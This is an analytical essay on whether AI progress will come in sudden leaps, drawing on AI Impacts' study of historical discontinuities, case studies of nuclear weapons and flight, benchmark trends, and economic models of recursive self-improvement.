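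AI systems became far more capable between Ford's interviews in 2018 and the autumn of 2026, while leading researchers continued to disagree about principles. This counts against any claim that a divided field can't make rapid progress. A sceptic can answer that none of this progress was towards general AI, but she then needs to say in advance what would be. Byrnes offers such a test, which requires AI to write a business plan, found a company and increase its revenue to $1 billion a year without human help. He expects language models never to pass it.

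Choosing between one insight and many steps is harder, because it requires agreement on what counts as a step. In the model, the probability of five years without a completed step is 3% if ten steps are needed and 77% if one insight is missing. AI has had no such gap since 2012 if its improvements count as steps, which seems to favour ten steps. Christiano could count each improvement in language models as one. Byrnes regards those improvements as workarounds for a method that lacks the core, so on his view no step has been completed.

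Past predictions haven't shown which side is right either. In 2021 Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which is roughly what happened. But Yudkowsky also expected OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, to improve over the following years, in jumps. A better test is how long AI takes to go from matching people's output in a field to having twice the impact. Christiano estimated about a year, and he thought Yudkowsky's view implied much less time. Anyone can check this field by field, long before general AI exists.

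Even this test may reveal a missing insight too late, because Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it surpasses people. He expects at most two years of warning, and doesn't rule out a single training run taking the AI from irrelevance to superintelligence within a week.

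## Testing maturity as a forecasting signal against the record

The arguments about disagreement, crowding and settled theory all predict when sudden advances should happen, so past advances could test them. Such a test would require a measure of suddenness that does not depend on how surprised people were at the time.

### Measuring a jump in years

The usual measure is how many years ahead of the earlier trend a result came. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) gives the example of suspension bridges. The longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, an average of 3.8 metres a year. In 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the record by more than 500 metres. That increase would have taken about 132 years at the old rate but took two, so the bridge came about 130 years early.

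The size of a jump depends on how the analyst extends the trend. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. Grace (2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in *Discontinuous progress in history*. But ship sizes had been following a steeper curve that heads towards infinity at a particular date, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

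Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them harder to detect in a fast-moving field. The winning error rate in the ImageNet contest fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, then by 9.4 points when a neural network won in 2012. At the previous year's rate, that was about four years of progress in one, so the network was about three years early. To be ten years early, it would have had to cut the error by 26.4 points, but the 2011 error was only 25.8%. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) also tried versions of the measure without this limit, and the network was still less than ten years ahead. A result that overturns a field's methods can therefore count as only a small jump on this measure.

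### Thirty-eight trends

Grace, Korzekwa and others at AI Impacts collected suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, found historical data for 38 trends in about 21 areas, and looked for jumps worth at least ten years of progress. They called a jump large if it was worth at least a century of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and twelve had a jump that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps. The table summarises Grace's explanations for them, some of which are guesses.

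| Event | Measure | Years early | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid-building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
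| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | About 130 | A busy crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets finally had the range |
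| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | An unexpected class of material |

Only the bridge, the bomb and the superconductor have much to do with the state of a theory. The bridge and the bomb relied on new theory, while the superconductor, a material that conducts electricity without resistance when cold enough, went against an accepted one. Physicists had taken the theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvins, but this material superconducted above 90. Agreement on principles did not prevent that leap, and probably made it more surprising.

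The study somewhat supports the idea that crowding makes progress gradual. Trends in features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged two large jumps each. The six trends that came closer to measuring what a product was for, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day, had none. Grace leaves open whether jumps are rarer where people try harder to improve something, and six trends are too few to settle the question.

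AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit on the rate for technology in general. Its judgments of robustness were subjective, and much of the older data is poor. Large, robust jumps occurred about once per thousand years of each trend but accounted for about 14% of all the progress. The yearly rate is low partly because some trends include centuries in which almost nothing changed, so the share of progress is probably the more useful figure for a field moving as fast as AI.

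Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest superconducting temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvins a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 kelvins a year. This pattern could help a forecaster after a jump has happened, but Grace warns that it was a quick observation that needs checking.

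### Fission and flight

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a leap that theory made possible. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, Britain's leading nuclear physicist, dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a nuclear chain reaction, though he did not know which element could sustain one. The following year, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and probably split it, but thought they had made heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nucleus might have broken apart, but almost nobody followed this up.

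Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the chemical evidence for fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. After that, calculation came before construction. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated how much of the rare form of uranium a bomb would need. Their figure was much too low, but it persuaded officials that a bomb was practical. A reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction in December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Physicists were so confident in a second design, which used uranium, that they never tested a complete bomb of that type before it was used on Hiroshima.

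Over a thousand years, chemical explosives had improved from about half as strong as TNT to twice as strong. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT for their weight. Grace adds that by the time people understood such weapons were possible, they were already worth pursuing on a huge scale, and that the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A nuclear bomb also needs a minimum mass of material, so it could not start as a slightly better explosive.

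Powered flight had much less theory behind it. When the Wright brothers found that published figures for lift did not match their gliders, they built a wind tunnel in 1901 and tested about 200 wing shapes. Most of the mathematical theory that engineers now use to calculate lift came after the brothers' first powered flight in 1903. No airspeed record was then ten or more years ahead of the previous trend until 1956, when a British jet set one that was 19 years ahead.

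These two cases give weaker support than they seem to for the view that settled theory produces leaps. Physicists could calculate a design while aircraft builders had to improve theirs by trial, but flight also produced a jump of 351 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Wrights' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record ocean liner in 1909, so it would have been only six years ahead of the ships if it could have crossed the ocean. Aircraft did not have the range until 1919, and sixteen years of gradual gains in speed then entered the Atlantic record all at once. Nuclear weapons did not clearly reduce the cost of an explosion of a given size.

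It is also hard to say how mature nuclear physics was. Its researchers shared quantum mechanics and similar laboratory methods, yet they misread the evidence for fission for four years. A forecaster in 1938 could have defended calling the field either mature or immature. She would have learned much more by reading the journals in 1939, which reported fission more than six years before the record for explosives changed.

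### Are advances in AI research unusually uneven?

A field in which a few discoveries supply most of the progress should be more prone to leaps. Some years after his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson proposed a test of whether AI is such a field on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Researchers had found that most disciplines have nearly the same distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the average for its discipline and year. A paper with 50 citations in a field that averages 10 then scores the same as one with 10 citations in a field that averages 2. Hanson reasoned that if AI depended unusually heavily on big discoveries, its citations should be unusually concentrated, and he expected they would not be.

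Hanson proposes the test and predicts the result, but his post includes no citation data for AI. He also admits that citations may reflect only a discovery's rank within its field. If the best paper of the year always gets the most attention, however much better it is than the next, citation patterns will look alike in every field. He suggests that patent value might be a better measure.

Citations are very unevenly distributed in most disciplines, where they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With an illustrative standard deviation of 1.14 in natural logarithms, the top tenth of papers would receive about 44% of all citations. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view that, measured by citations, progress does not come in large lumps in any field. A more cautious reading is that AI may be no lumpier than other fields, which would still allow large advances.

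*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify the ideas responsible. They trained small models with and without particular improvements, compared transformers with the earlier recurrent networks, and extrapolated the results to the amounts of computation used in 2023.

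| Change | Estimated gain in efficiency | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent networks to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and training text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

Because the gains multiply, each idea's share of the total is calculated from logarithms. Two ideas account for 88% of the total gain. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress comes in rare, large steps separated by long periods of refinement.

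But a large idea can produce its gains gradually. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments it was about 8 times at a modest level of performance and 29 times at a better one, and Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times for the computation available in 2017. As companies spent more on training, they gained more from the same discovery over several years. This also makes the next such idea hard to spot, because it may look ordinary, or even harmful, in a small test.

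The estimate of 352 relies on extrapolating far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters. The study also stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning. It is reasonable evidence that a few ideas dominated one kind of progress, but much weaker evidence about how many ideas will matter next.

### Smooth totals and abrupt parts

The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of overall ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length before answering. Since September 2024, it has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year.

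Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch's index in November 2026, according to Globaia, which charts the scores and asks whether the jump is a one-off. A line rising 14 points a year from OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored about 137 in September 2024, reaches 167 in November 2026. A line with the same slope from o1, which scored 143 in December 2024, reaches between 169 and 170. Fable 5.2 was therefore four to six months ahead of these lines. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models, which can move scores by a few points, so even this small jump is uncertain.

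METR's time horizon has also risen quickly without an obvious break. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025 and about 12 hours early in 2026. From 2022 to 2025 the horizon doubled roughly every four months. But METR considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level. If a new model could suddenly do a month's work alone, this measure would show little more than a horizon above 16 hours.

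Results on single benchmarks look very different. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from below 10% with Opus 4.5 in early 2026 to 88% with Fable 5 in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75% in between, so the field as a whole moved in smaller steps than Anthropic did. Epoch corrected the problem set in June, so the scores may not come from exactly the same problems. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports scores of 69.9% and 56.3% for the same two models on a coding test.

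Both patterns can come from the same steady improvement. Epoch assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve as the index rises, and some of the curves are steep. In the invented example below, ability rises by 14 points a year, and three benchmarks with steep curves have midpoints at 160, 174 and 188.

| Index | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
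| 153 | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 167 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 33% |
| 181 | 100% | 94% | 6% | 67% |
| 195 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 98% |

Every year one benchmark rises from 6% to 94%, while the average rises by almost the same amount each time. A company that needs only the skill in benchmark B would see a sudden advance in the third row, while an economist watching the average would see nothing unusual. Whether AI progress is sudden therefore depends on what is measured, and a steadily rising average does not rule out abrupt effects in particular industries.

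The reverse can also happen when small gains have little effect until they cross a threshold, as in Yudkowsky's example of a chain reaction. In such cases the parts are a better guide than the total. A missile that coasts across the Atlantic must travel at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. As Grace observes, someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted a jump in the speed of weapons before it happened. That forecaster would not have needed to know how much rocket engineers agreed.

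### When AI systems do the research

All these trends come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over more of it, steps that used to take years could follow one another much faster.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI would keep speeding up its own development even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model it happens if:

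a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage change in the amount of algorithmic improvement per year when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI.
- b is the percentage gain in AI capability from algorithms that are 1% more efficient.
- c is the percentage change in yearly improvement when AI becomes 1% more capable.

The threshold is 1 because growth is measured as a percentage. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the yearly improvement has to more than double for the growth rate to rise. With invented values of 0.4 for a, 0.5 for b and 1 for c, the total is 0.9, and progress gradually slows. If c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and progress accelerates. A modest change in how much AI helps researchers can therefore determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

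Cunningham and colleagues calculate that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is increasing. The index rises 14 points in a year, so with compounding, 9% a point multiplies productivity by 3.3 over that year and 15% by 7.1.

The 9% comes from reports of how much faster engineers work, which is not the same as how much faster a laboratory does research. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80% of the company's code and that code output per person has risen eightfold. If coding had been half the work of research and the other half had not changed, an eightfold gain in coding would make research only 1.8 times as fast overall.

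METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was making research inside the company about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to 3 times. The index had risen by about 29 points since early 2025, when coding agents were new. If the whole speed-up dates from that period, it is between 2% and 4% a point, well short of both 9% and 15%. The comparison is rough because the two studies may not mean the same thing by research productivity, and an average over the whole period hides any recent rise. Zvi thinks METR's estimate is already high enough to undermine Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed one of the company's thresholds for autonomy.

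In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Shortages of data, computation or human judgement could each stop it early, but the economists did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these. The work of Gundlach and colleagues gives some support to the idea of a computation shortage, because the best ideas of the past decade produced gains only in large training runs. Other models give more dramatic results. In a simple simulation from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to unlimited growth within six years.

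A steady trend so far is only weak evidence against such outcomes. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a number like an epidemic's reproduction number. When it exceeds 1, improvements build on one another. A field can pass that point before anyone sees an acceleration. If each year's gain were 1.05 times the last, the index would gain 14 points one year and 14.7 the next, a difference far too small to detect in Epoch's data. Progress can also be fast without any feedback, for instance because companies are buying more chips.

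Faster research is also different from a larger single advance. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings 1.9 years of progress and puts the field 0.9 years ahead of its trend. Research would have to run at 11 times its old pace to put the field ten years ahead after one year. Automation could still bring a single missing insight sooner. If AI doubled the number of serious attempts, a 5% yearly chance of finding it would become almost 10%, and the average wait would fall from 20 years to about 10. Its effects could be abrupt or gradual, depending on the insight.

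### What a weak signal does to a forecast

AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured, not by how far the people in each field agreed, so we can't tell from its data how often fragmentation came before a leap. The following example uses only invented numbers to show how strong the connection would have to be to be useful.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 20% chance of a leap in the next ten years. She then learns that fields were fragmented before 75% of past leaps, and that AI is fragmented too. To update her forecast, she also needs to know how often fields were fragmented when no leap followed. Suppose the answer is 67%. Out of 100 comparable periods, the numbers would be as follows.

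| | Fragmented | Not fragmented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leap followed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| No leap followed | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

Of the 69 fragmented periods, 15 ended in a leap, or about 22%, so her forecast rises from 20% by two percentage points. If AI had not been fragmented, it would have fallen to 5 out of 31, or 16%. The size of the change depends on how much more common fragmentation was in periods that ended in a leap (75%) than in quiet periods (67%), a ratio of about 1.1. Raising a forecast from 20% to 50% would take a ratio of 4, which would require fields to have been fragmented in only about 19% of the quiet periods.

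Even the ratio of 1.1 would be very uncertain. If the percentages came from 12 leaps and 12 quiet periods, they would represent nine leaps (75%) and eight quiet periods (67%). Reclassifying one of those nine leaps would remove the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.7 to 1.9, giving an updated forecast between 14% and 32%, so the forecaster could not tell whether fragmentation makes a leap more or less likely. To distinguish a ratio of 1.1 from no effect, she would need about 230 leaps and as many quiet periods, but AI Impacts found ten large, robust events in more than four thousand years.

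Those ten are not independent either, since four concern crossing the Atlantic. Someone who knows that a leap occurred may also be quicker to notice the quarrels that came before it. Nuclear physics in 1938 could be classified either way. Two careful historians could disagree about several of the twelve leaps, and each disagreement would change the forecast more than the signal does.
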